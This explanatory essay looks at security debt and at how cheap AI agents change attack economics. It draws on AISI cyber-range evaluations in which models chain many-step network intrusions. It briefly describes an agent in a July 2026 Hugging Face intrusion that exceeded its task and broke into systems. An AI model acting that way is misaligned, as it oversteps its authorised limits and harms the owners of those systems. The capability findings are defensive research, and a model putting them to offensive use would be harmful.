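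Choosing which flaws to fix first has become harder. The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, adds details such as severity to CVE records. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have given priority to flaws that are listed in CISA's catalogue or that affect software used by the federal government or other critical software. They have not scheduled work on the rest, so system owners can still learn that those flaws exist but get less help in judging them.

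Atkinson takes seriously the objection that this hardly matters. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, found that only about 7% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were either in CISA's catalogue or had more than a 10% predicted chance of exploitation. On that basis, owners could safely postpone most repairs. But the predictions come from a statistical model of attacks from a period when skilled labour limited what attackers could try. If agents make more flaws worth exploiting, the 7% will be too low, and the reason for postponing some repairs will no longer hold.

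### Why defenders publish exploits

A bare CVE notice may give little more than the affected product and the type of flaw. An attacker still has to locate the flaw, work out how to trigger it and turn that into a usable attack. A technical article can save them the search, and code that crashes the program shows how to trigger the flaw. A working exploit saves nearly all the remaining effort, and thousands of less skilled people can reuse one skilled person's work for as long as unpatched machines remain.

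Defenders publish exploit code because they need it too. An administrator can use it to check that a patch fixed the vulnerability, which is worthwhile because about 7% of fixes fail. Security firms use it to write software that detects attacks. Publication also pressures vendors, some of whom might ignore a private report for years if nobody could embarrass them.

In March 2021, attackers were breaking into thousands of mail servers through flaws in Microsoft Exchange. About a week after Microsoft released patches, a researcher published exploit code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub removed the code because attackers were using the flaws. Critics objected that a patch already existed and that GitHub hosted plenty of similar code aimed at other companies' products. That June, GitHub adopted rules that allow exploit code for research but let the company restrict code that supports ongoing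 attacks.

The case for withholding exploit code depends on whether attackers can quickly write their own. If they can, withholding it mainly handicaps defenders, but if most can't, it gives slow owners time to patch. Agents that can write an exploit from a short vulnerability notice would shorten that time, so withholding code would protect fewer people. Such agents would also make the notices more dangerous, although owners would still need them to learn which flaws to repair.

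### Hard cases for the definition

A factory computer with ten missing patches and no network connection has security debt, because its owner could install the patches, but it gives an outsider no usable access. Tenable similarly rates a new flaw on an isolated system as far less risky than an old one on an internet-facing machine with a weak login. If a technician later connects the factory computer so that its manufacturer can service it remotely, all ten unpatched flaws may immediately become reachable.

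A flaw that nobody has found is harder to classify as debt. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug let a stranger crash a machine over the network. For most of those 27 years it wasn't debt, because skilled people had looked for such mistakes and missed it. Now that an AI model can find bugs like this, vendors who don't run such searches take on more debt even if they write no new code, because they are leaving flaws in place that they could find. Their customers, who usually can't inspect the code, take on debt only when a fix becomes available.

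A patch can also reveal the flaw it repairs. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and Atkinson warns that AI may do this faster than owners can install the fix. Owners can know about the flaw from the day the patch is released, but it becomes security debt only after they have had a reasonable time to act. CISA gives federal agencies three days to fix the worst flaws, while Veracode counts a flaw as debt only after it has gone unfixed for a year.

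Atkinson cites a Google estimate that exploitation begins, on average, seven days before a patch is available. He describes this as the debt being called in early, but an owner who has no patch to install yet is facing a zero-day rather than a fix they put off. The average also covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few exploited long before a patch existed can make it much earlier.

### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

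Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Related methods let a website prove its identity. Many of these methods depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help secure the internet while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". The companies didn't name the affected methods or explain how they found the weaknesses. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

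Three days earlier, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), CISA and the White House cyber office had issued a joint statement. They confirmed that the discoveries affect some cryptography in use, but judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. A mathematical weakness can make an attack easier but still far from practical. Only people who have seen the findings know how much easier these weaknesses make an attack.

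A hypothetical bank used only approved encryption and made every repair, and no test available to its engineers would have found the weakness. Its systems have not changed since November, but the bank now has a warning and an approved replacement. Any weak methods it still uses after a reasonable time will be security debt.

It is hard to say how long a reasonable time is, because encryption is part of nearly every device and connection, and both ends of a connection have to support the new method. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their own encryption several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Most organisations have less money and fewer specialists. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that the best measure of readiness is how easily an organisation can switch methods, since any method may fail.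 Quantum computers had already given owners a reason to make this change, so an organisation that had ignored earlier warnings was arguably in security debt before the December announcement.

Secrecy makes the work harder to plan. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that NSA guidance tells operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several cryptographic methods, including some in wide use. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, said that his firm had been briefed but couldn't yet share all the details. He advised assuming that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two families of methods that protect much of the web. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that the public and policymakers have to rely on scraps of information that may be wrong. As he understands it, the outside experts who know the details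 have had to promise not to discuss them.

In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two attacks in full, one on a proposed signature method called HAWK and the other on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in use. The case for secrecy is stronger for the December methods than for an ordinary software flaw with a patch, because publishing them could help attackers while most owners are still years from finishing the replacement. But the methods may not stay secret, since two companies found weaknesses separately and Anthropic points out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research.

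Replacing the encryption will come too late for some data. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces an NSA release in which the agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they become able to. If the bank changes its encryption now, any copies that somebody else has already made will still have the old encryption.

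## Why most of these openings go unused, and what cheap labour changes

An attacker will use an opening, such as a leaked key or an unpatched server, only if they can find and reach it, it still works, and using it brings in more than it costs. Owners can check the first two conditions, but the third depends on the attacker.

Suppose a dentist's booking server has an unpatched flaw, and the data on it would earn a criminal $300. A criminal who has to pay a specialist $500 to break in will leave the server alone, but one who can get the same work done for $50 will attack it. Lower costs for attackers can therefore increase the number of openings worth using, even in a year when nobody leaks a key or finds a flaw.

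### Why careless users mostly escape harm

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why so many people with poor security come to no harm. In one survey they cited, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%.

The saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link fits an attacker determined to get at one particular victim. It can't fit everybody, because there are far too few attackers to study each of two billion internet users. An attacker who is after money targets a crowd instead, without knowing in advance who is careless or rich. The attacker pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones, so the attack has to make a profit on average.

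The paper's main example uses invented figures. Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, software can discover the dog's name for 1% of people, and it can discover the bank username for 1%. Only about one person in a million meets all three conditions. A criminal who knew who that person was could easily empty the account, but finding out means processing a million people. If a hundred criminals try this, they all get into the same account, each taking on average a hundredth of the money. People who use their dog's name escape because too few others do the same for the attack to be profitable.

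*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) shows how hard it is for attackers to pick out good targets in advance when those targets are rare. If one target in 10,000 is profitable, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, they must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest. By Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even though doctors have had decades of data to learn from. Criminals must also attack many people before they can learn what a good target looks like.

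### The break-even rule

For an attacker who wants money, an attempt is worth making if

chance of success × value of success > cost of the attempt.

The cost of an attack includes finding the target and turning the access into money. In a hypothetical example, an opening offers a one-in-a-thousand chance of something worth $2,000, so an attempt is worth $2 on average. The attacker would lose an average of $3 if checking the opening took $5 of a person's time, but would gain an average of $1.80 if an agent could do it for 20 cents.

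As labour gets cheaper, the number of additional openings worth trying depends on how value is spread among them. The table keeps the one-in-a-thousand chance and compares two invented populations, each with 1,000 openings worth more than $5,000. In the first, each time the minimum value is halved, the number of openings that meet it doubles. In the second, a few rich victims hold most of the value, and each halving adds only 19%.

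| Cost of an attempt | Value needed to break even | Openings worth trying, value widely spread | Openings worth trying, value concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $1 | $1,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| 20 cents | $200 | 25,000 | 2,200 |
| 2 cents | $20 | 250,000 | 4,000 |

When the cost falls from $5 to 20 cents, the expected number of break-ins rises from one to 25 in the first population but only to about two in the second. Nobody has measured which population real openings resemble more. In both, the added victims are poorer than the original ones, because the richest were already worth a person's time. *Who Pays?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from a law firm in 2026. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of $4.4 million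 is worth $4,400, enough to pay for days of skilled work.

Cheaper attempts also make it easier to sort targets. Herley's attacker needed one success in 20 attempts, which required a sign 500 times as common among good targets as among the rest. If the cost of an attempt falls by a factor of 25, from $5 to 20 cents, the attacker needs only one success in 500. A sign about 20 times as common among good targets is then enough, which is not far from what a mammogram achieves.

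The price of agent work varies with the job. The agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested solved RAND's entire set of hacking exercises for less than $20. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype in which a language model directs a ransomware attack, locking a victim's files until the victim pays. A full run cost about 70 cents in model fees. The search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000, or about $20 a run, according to the blog essay *Failure got cheap*. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a $20 attempt pays only if the prize is worth more than $20,000. Long searches are therefore still a poor way to attack a small target such as a dental practice, unless the attacker has good reason to expect better odds.

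### What Carlini and colleagues tested

Carlini and colleagues apply a similar formula to a whole campaign. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the exploit. That upfront cost has kept criminals away from obscure software. Language models could lower it, or get more money out of each victim. The team tested both possibilities with models from early 2025.

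Researchers had a model look for flaws in 200 obscure browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported problems in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 of these, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the time people spent checking the reports. The researchers judged that criminals wouldn't find this worthwhile, since companies with millions of users were paying an average reward of only $501 for flaws of the same type. Only one of the developers they warned replied, which suggests that flaws in such software may stay unfixed long after someone finds them.

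Researchers used half a million emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, to test how much a thief could get from one victim's files. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords for $1.50, but almost a third of its results were wrong. Language models found over 600, with fewer than 5% wrong, but cost $60 to $100. The researchers calculated that the extra expense pays off if a password is worth more than 40 cents. One model also inferred from an employee's messages that he was having an affair with a colleague, which a keyword search would miss and a blackmailer could use. Running that model on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars. The researchers also scanned a million random images from the web, at about a cent each, and found 12 with sensitive financial information, at a cost of more than $800 per image found.

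The paper found most of these attacks too expensive in May 2025 but predicted that this would change because model prices were falling quickly. One of OpenAI's small models already found passwords in the emails more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

Later work has mostly extended the argument. *Ransomware 3.0* applies it to small victims whom gangs had considered unprofitable, and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* adds that a low success rate doesn't matter much when attempts are cheap and numerous. *Failure got cheap*, a reply to Carlini and colleagues written after the price falls of 2026, shifts the emphasis from which targets become profitable to how many attempts an attacker can afford. But its author notes that one broker still offers up to $7 million for a complete way into an iPhone, so the hardest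 attacks haven't become cheap.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) objects to estimating the cost of an attack from the cost of running a model. A suspected flaw, a test that triggers it and a dependable exploit are different goods with different buyers, so making suspected flaws cheaper to find doesn't make dependable exploits cheap. The paper also argues that much of the saving goes to defenders, who can use a suspected flaw or a draft repair straight away. This is a fair criticism of estimates for new flaws, but it matters less for old ones, which are already public, often along with an exploit.

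### What "tireless" means

People often describe agents as tireless, a word that covers several separate advantages. One is that an agent can work all night. This gets the attacker a result sooner but doesn't save money, because the attacker pays for the model's use and doubling the hours roughly doubles the bill.

Running many copies at once has a larger effect. Suppose an attacker wants to check 1,000 servers for a newly published flaw, at 15 minutes each. One person would need 250 hours, or just over six working weeks. That is about as long as the median time for a full repair, which Verizon puts at 43 days, so many of the servers would have patches by then. A hundred copies of an agent working at the same speed would finish in two and a half hours. Each check costs the same, but the attacker reaches more of the servers before they are patched.

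Some leaks, such as a password in the middle of a document, can be found only by reading through messy data, which agents can do. Carlini and colleagues translated some of the Enron documents and found that a conventional tool detected only 21 passwords in the Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin versions, while a language model's results varied by no more than 6% between languages. Leaks that were safe because they were tedious to read, or were in a language the thief didn't know, lose that protection.

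The last advantage is that agents don't get bored, and much of cybercrime is dull. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who worked for criminal services were underpaid, overworked and bored. Bored workers skip steps and quit. Agents have other failings. In RAND's tests a person occasionally had to step in when a process froze, and researchers could not confirm a flaw in 35 of the 54 browser extensions that the model flagged. Carlini and colleagues answer that an attacker who makes a mistaken attempt loses only that attempt. That holds if the agent can test its own findings cheaply, but in their experiment people had to do the testing.

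### Limits that cheap labour may not remove

Simple scripts made mass attacks cheap long before language models. Florêncio and Herley mention a spam campaign that reached 350 million people, and credential stuffing likewise uses scripts to try leaked passwords on many accounts. Hughes and colleagues searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and found that most technical work already relied on ready-made code. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because a ready-made script was easier to use. The researchers also found almost no discussion of using agents to run the business side of cybercrime, and no market for it.

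This is good evidence about what ordinary criminals were doing, but the latest posts the authors quote are from the end of 2025, a few months before the models that RAND tested. They also caution that more professional groups may not discuss their methods on such forums. A script only works where the targets are alike. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, separates attacks that take hardly any more effort as the number of victims grows from attacks that take effort for each one. Herley later argued that most types of attack belong to the second group. Agents add little where a script already works, but they could matter a great deal where every server or document is a little different, as long as the work for each victim becomes cheap enough.

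Turning access into money is a more serious obstacle. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on in an irreversible form. A mule can make one or two transfers before the bank notices. According to Herley, the supply of mules limited the theft of bank passwords more than the supply of passwords did. Florêncio and Herley cite reports that stolen credentials sold for a fraction of a cent per dollar, as one would expect if thieves had more access than they could use. Carlini and colleagues ran into the same obstacle. Their model filled in a $500 transfer on a bank's website for about $3, but they noted that the bank asks for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient.

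Extortion has weakened this limit since 2011, because victims send the money themselves, often in cryptocurrency. Gangs still need people to negotiate with victims and to collect and launder the payments. Suppose a gang has enough people to handle ten victims a month. If agents give it access to 1,000 companies instead of 50, it will still collect from ten a month, though it can pick richer ones. The number of victims would rise in proportion to access only if agents took over this work too, and Hughes and colleagues saw little sign of that.

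Florêncio and Herley assume that the risk of arrest is negligible. Criminals who disagree have to weigh that risk, and cheaper labour doesn't reduce it much. An agent can replace an accomplice who might have talked to the police, but the company that runs the model may keep records. Criminals can avoid that by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

Large numbers of attempts also attract attention. In Florêncio and Herley's model, a bank's fraud checks reduce the return on every kind of attack. If such checks stopped 95 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise succeed in the example above, the expected value would drop from $2 to 10 cents, and even the 20-cent agent would lose money. But detection protects a victim only if somebody responds. During the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, an agent took some 17,600 actions, most of which led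 nowhere. The company's monitoring connected the signals but rated the alert too low to wake the staff on call, according to *Failure got cheap*. RAND's exercises had no defenders, so they can't show how often an agent's failed attempts would lead to its detection. Conditions at a small firm with no security staff are probably much like those in the exercises.

Attackers also compete with each other, since anyone can rent the same agents. If ten attackers go after the $2 opening, each can expect 20 cents on average, which only covers the cost of trying. This competition reduces attackers' income but does little to protect the owner, because new attackers have a reason to join until the profit is gone. By then, ten attackers have tried the opening instead of none.

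### Attackers who do not want money

Florêncio and Herley leave out attackers who act from revenge or curiosity, and well-resourced groups that pursue a chosen target for months. Herley points out that for many of these people, getting in is the whole aim. They don't need mules, and a spy loses little if another spy has already copied the same files. The break-even rule still loosely applies, because their time and money are limited, but the value of success is whatever the target is worth to them.

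Cheap labour helps such attackers to different degrees. Carlini and colleagues expected little benefit for governments, which can already pay experts to attack the targets they care about most. Agents could still let governments attack people and organisations once too minor to justify an expert's time. The change is probably greatest for someone with a grudge against one person. A vengeful former employee doesn't have to sort through a million strangers to find a target, and doesn't care whether the attack makes a profit. This attacker lacked skill, but in RAND's tests an agent supplied it for a few dollars.

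An agent that exceeds its task isn't trying to make money. The one that broke into Hugging Face demanded no ransom and had no buyer for what it found. Somebody else was paying for its computing, so it had no financial reason to skip an opening that would earn a thief too little.

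## Chaining small weaknesses into a serious breach

Chaining means using one weakness to reach another, so a weakness that exposes nothing valuable by itself can still be useful to an intruder. Suppose an intruder logs in with a junior employee's leaked password and can read only a shared folder. The folder contains a password for a test computer, and whoever set up that computer used the same password for the company's backups. The intruder can now copy everything the company has backed up.

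Organisations usually rank flaws one at a time, which hides such combinations. The most common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Its base score describes only the flaw itself, so an unpatched program gets the same score on a computer that displays the canteen menu as on one connected to the payroll system. The repeated password in the example gets no score because it isn't a flaw in a product. A company could therefore fix every severe flaw on its list and still leave the intruder's whole route open.

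### Attack graphs

In 1998 Cynthia Phillips and Laura Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, proposed drawing such routes as a graph. In a simple attack graph, each node is a state of access, such as being able to read the shared folder. Each edge is a weakness or a credential that takes the attacker from one state to another, so leaked passwords and unpatched servers appear in the same graph. A path from the outside to the attacker's goal is a complete attack. According to *Ontology-based Attack Graph Enrichment* (2022), early researchers used these graphs to find out whether an attacker could reach a given goal.

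Large networks have too many attack paths to draw by hand. In 2002 Oleg Sheyner and colleagues automated the work with a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach for violations of a rule. The rule might be that no outsider controls the payroll computer, and each sequence of steps that breaks it is an attack path. In the type of graph this produces, each node describes the state of the whole network, and *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) points out that the same attack can appear many times with its steps in a different order. Ten weaknesses that an attacker can use in any order produce 1,024 possible states, and twenty produce more than a million.

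Later graphs avoid this growth with the assumption that attackers never lose access they have gained. The order of the steps then doesn't matter, so the graph needs only one node for each piece of access. The assumption suits an undefended network, but it fails when somebody notices the intruder and locks them out.

A graph of possible attack routes doesn't show which ones are likely. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such models, reports that Liu and Man combined attack graphs with Bayesian networks in 2005. These networks are a standard way to calculate the probabilities of events that depend on each other. In 2012 Poolsappasit and colleagues added possible repairs and their costs. An owner can use their version to estimate the return on each repair, according to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023).

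The table describes an invented company with five states of access. The attacker starts outside and wants the customer records.

| From | To | What allows the move | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Public web server | A severe flaw | 90% |
| Outside | Employee's account | A weak login | 30% |
| Public web server | Employee's account | A minor mistake in the settings | 10% |
| Employee's account | Administrator's account | The same password on both | 80% |
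| Administrator's account | Customer records | Ordinary permission | 100% |

The attacker has a 30% chance of reaching the employee's account directly and a 90% × 10% = 9% chance of reaching it through the web server. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.70 × 0.91, or about 36%. Multiplying by 80% for the shared password gives a 29% chance of reaching the records. Fixing the severe flaw reduces that to 24%. Changing the administrator's password reduces it to zero, because both routes need that password.

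A severe flaw sometimes matters more than reused passwords. If the company kept its customer records on the web server, the severe flaw would need fixing first. The priority of each weakness depends on what an attacker can reach through it, which severity scores don't show.

The probabilities are the least reliable part of these graphs. The worked example in *Exact Inference Techniques* uses probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 taken from severity scores, but severity is a poor guide to how often an attack succeeds. The probability also depends on the attacker. A misconfiguration that one intruder in ten would notice may be obvious to an agent that reads every file.

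### How the chances combine

*Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) gives the basic formula. The chance that an attacker completes a step is the chance that the step works once its preconditions are met, multiplied by the chance of meeting each precondition. For a path of four steps that each work half the time, this gives

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%.

An owner might find that reassuring, but a network can have many such paths. If there are twenty and they are independent, the attacker fails only if every one of them fails. The chance that at least one works is

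1 − (1 − 0.0625)²⁰ ≈ 0.72, or 72%.

Now suppose the owner halves the chance that each step succeeds, to 25%. Each path works only 0.4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the twenty works falls to about 7.5%. Precautions that fail a quarter of the time can protect a network fairly well if an attacker has to get past four of them. But if better tools double the chance of each step from 25% to 50%, the chance of a break-in rises almost tenfold.

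Real paths are rarely independent, because they share machines, passwords and staff. Suppose all twenty paths end at the same administrator login, which the attacker gets past half the time. The attacker has a 93% chance of reaching the login by at least one path, but only about a 47% chance of both reaching it and getting through. If the owner adds a second proof of identity that cuts the chance of getting past the login from 50% to 5%, the overall chance drops below 5%. In the previous example, halving the chance of every step achieved less than this one change.

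If all twenty paths depend on the same four facts, such as whether a particular employee reused a password, they succeed or fail together. The chance that any path succeeds is then 6%, however many paths there are. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González et al., 2016) accounts for such dependencies by linking each state to the states that lead to it.

Shared elements can also help the attacker. If twenty machines have the same administrator password, a single leak can give access to all of them. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021) describes a different case, in which a machine has several flaws that all lead to the same higher level of access. If a company repairs two of three such flaws, the attacker can still get that access through the third.

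### The first tests of whole attacks

Tests on single flaws show whether an agent can take one step. To test whole chains, researchers use cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attack and defence. In late 2025, long chains still stopped most agents. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that the best models had gone from almost never solving its hard single tasks to solving about 60% of them. In larger environments, though, they lost track of what they had learned and did not reliably recover from dead ends. Irregular described increasingly long chains as an effective barrier but warned against relying on them.

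The longest series of range results comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The agent's goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database, which requires it to gather information, exploit flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, roughly as an intruder with a working leaked login might.

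AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The best attempt, which had a larger token budget, reached step 22. AISI estimated that this covered about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole attack, though it later raised its estimate of the total to 20 hours. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no attempt got past the third.

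Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also increased the number of steps agents completed by up to 59%, without requiring more skill from the person running them. The relationship was log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. If the trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need a billion tokens to average about 22 steps.

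A better model improved results without extra tokens. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens. The model was also the first to finish the range, in three of ten attempts.

| Model | Tokens allowed | Average steps out of 32 | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
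| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower, although it got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching the industrial equipment.

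The multiplication rule helps explain how completions could rise from none to six in ten so quickly. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the agent had one try at each, it would need a 96.3% success rate per step to finish three attacks in ten, and 98.4% to finish six. An increase of about two percentage points per step would double the number of completed attacks. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry, so these rates are only illustrative, but they show why an agent can seem far from finishing a long attack shortly before it succeeds.

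Failures in a long chain can also occur well before the step that seems to be the problem. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, gave agents tasks that required them to find a piece of information, take other actions and then use the information. In many failed attempts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had never found the information, although its problem seemed to be remembering it. A hint about which services used which protocol raised the share of attempts in which the model found the information from 65.5% to 95.4%. The same hint made the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash do worse, and finding the information no longer reliably predicted success. A defender who designs a network around one model's weakness may therefore find that the next model doesn't share it.

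Open-weight models have followed within months. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, according to NIST. It was well behind the most capable US models, which reached step 28.5 on average, but ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June 2026, which reached step 11. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, concludes that autonomous break-ins to weakly defended company networks are no longer limited to a few closed models.

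### A network with no planted route

The Last Ones contained a route through the network that its designers had put there for the agent to find. Someone solving such a puzzle knows that a solution exists, while an intruder in a real network may be looking for a route that isn't there, so critics could fairly say that the range measured puzzle-solving more than hacking.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no planted attack route. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated computer for administrators and automatic protection on individual machines. The agent started with a connection to the network but no login, and its only instruction was to gain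 administrative control of the research section.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cyber range in all 12 completed attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful attempt took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for much longer.

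The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate may be lower. With a 78% success rate, it would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Such attacks would be cheap even if the rate were much lower. At $168 an attempt, an attacker with a one-in-ten chance of breaching a comparable real company would break even on average if a breach were worth $1,680, excluding the cost of turning access into money.

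Besides combining familiar weaknesses, the models formed and tested hypotheses about how the protected systems behaved, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Zero Energy strongly supports the claim that agents can chain the weaknesses they find, but it also suggests that some agents could get into a network with little security debt.

However, the network did have some security debt. Its software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and the tests took place in mid-November. AISI had also switched off a built-in Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The most important flaw was a mistake in the network settings, which let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI therefore treats the attempts as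 starting from assumed compromise. The next version will test outside and inside starts separately, which should show how much the mistake helped.

OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were switched off too, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public model. They are more relevant to someone who gets around the safeguards, or to a future open-weight model of similar ability.

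Zero Energy is also smaller and tidier than most company networks, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. An agent in a real company would have more to search through and might waste time on machines that give it no further access. It would also have more openings to find, because much of a company's security debt comes from forgotten systems and careless users. Tests on the range can't show which effect is larger.

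### A wider set of targets

A model that does well on one network may do badly on another. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on a broader set of targets, which included 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, as well as eight simulated company networks containing 156 machines. It scored breaking in through the web separately from spreading through a network after entry.

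The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the coding agent Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. The systems often overlooked hidden parts of an application, failed partway through a chain, or succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next. These results look far weaker than those from Zero Energy, but GPT-5.5 is older than the Astra models, and the researchers limited the number of actions each system could take. The results are better evidence of how unevenly an agent can perform across targets than of what agents can do now.

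When the researchers told the systems which web pages had flaws and what kind, the success rate on web tasks roughly doubled to 33.0%. Giving the systems a map of the network and a list of its known flaws raised the rate on network tasks to 46.3%. Finding where to attack was therefore a large part of the difficulty. Real attackers get some of this help from public sources, since CVE records describe known flaws and leaked files sometimes describe a company's internal systems. Leaving a well-documented flaw unfixed makes it easier to find as well as to exploit.

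The systems also found flaws that the researchers hadn't known about, including one in a popular AI image-generation program. After an owner fixes the known flaws in such a network, agents can still look for others.

### When somebody is defending

AISI acknowledged in April that its ranges had no active defenders and agents weren't penalized for setting off alarms. It said it therefore couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy addressed the complaint about planted routes and added automatic protection, but nobody monitored or responded to the alerts.

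Detection matters more for long attacks than for short ones, because a defender has to catch only one step. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of triggering a response that ends the attack. Even if the agent gets every step right, a four-step attack would escape detection 81% of the time (0.95⁴), but a 32-step attack would escape only 19% of the time (0.95³²).

*Sovereign by necessity?* reports that in March 2026 the NCSC considered the attacks of current models noisy and fairly easy to detect. Liu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their agents, which triggered decoy machines on some networks and left other warning signs. But the agents also altered their attacks to get past protective software on some machines. Noisy attacks on an undefended test network are weak evidence that agents can't be stealthy, since being detected there has no consequences.

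According to Thesis9, AISI replies that the Zero Energy results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". A bigger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the agent could improve on them. This is a good reply to anyone who takes the results as the limit of what the models can do, but it doesn't answer the objection about defenders, because the success rate was measured on an undefended network and could be lower on a defended one.

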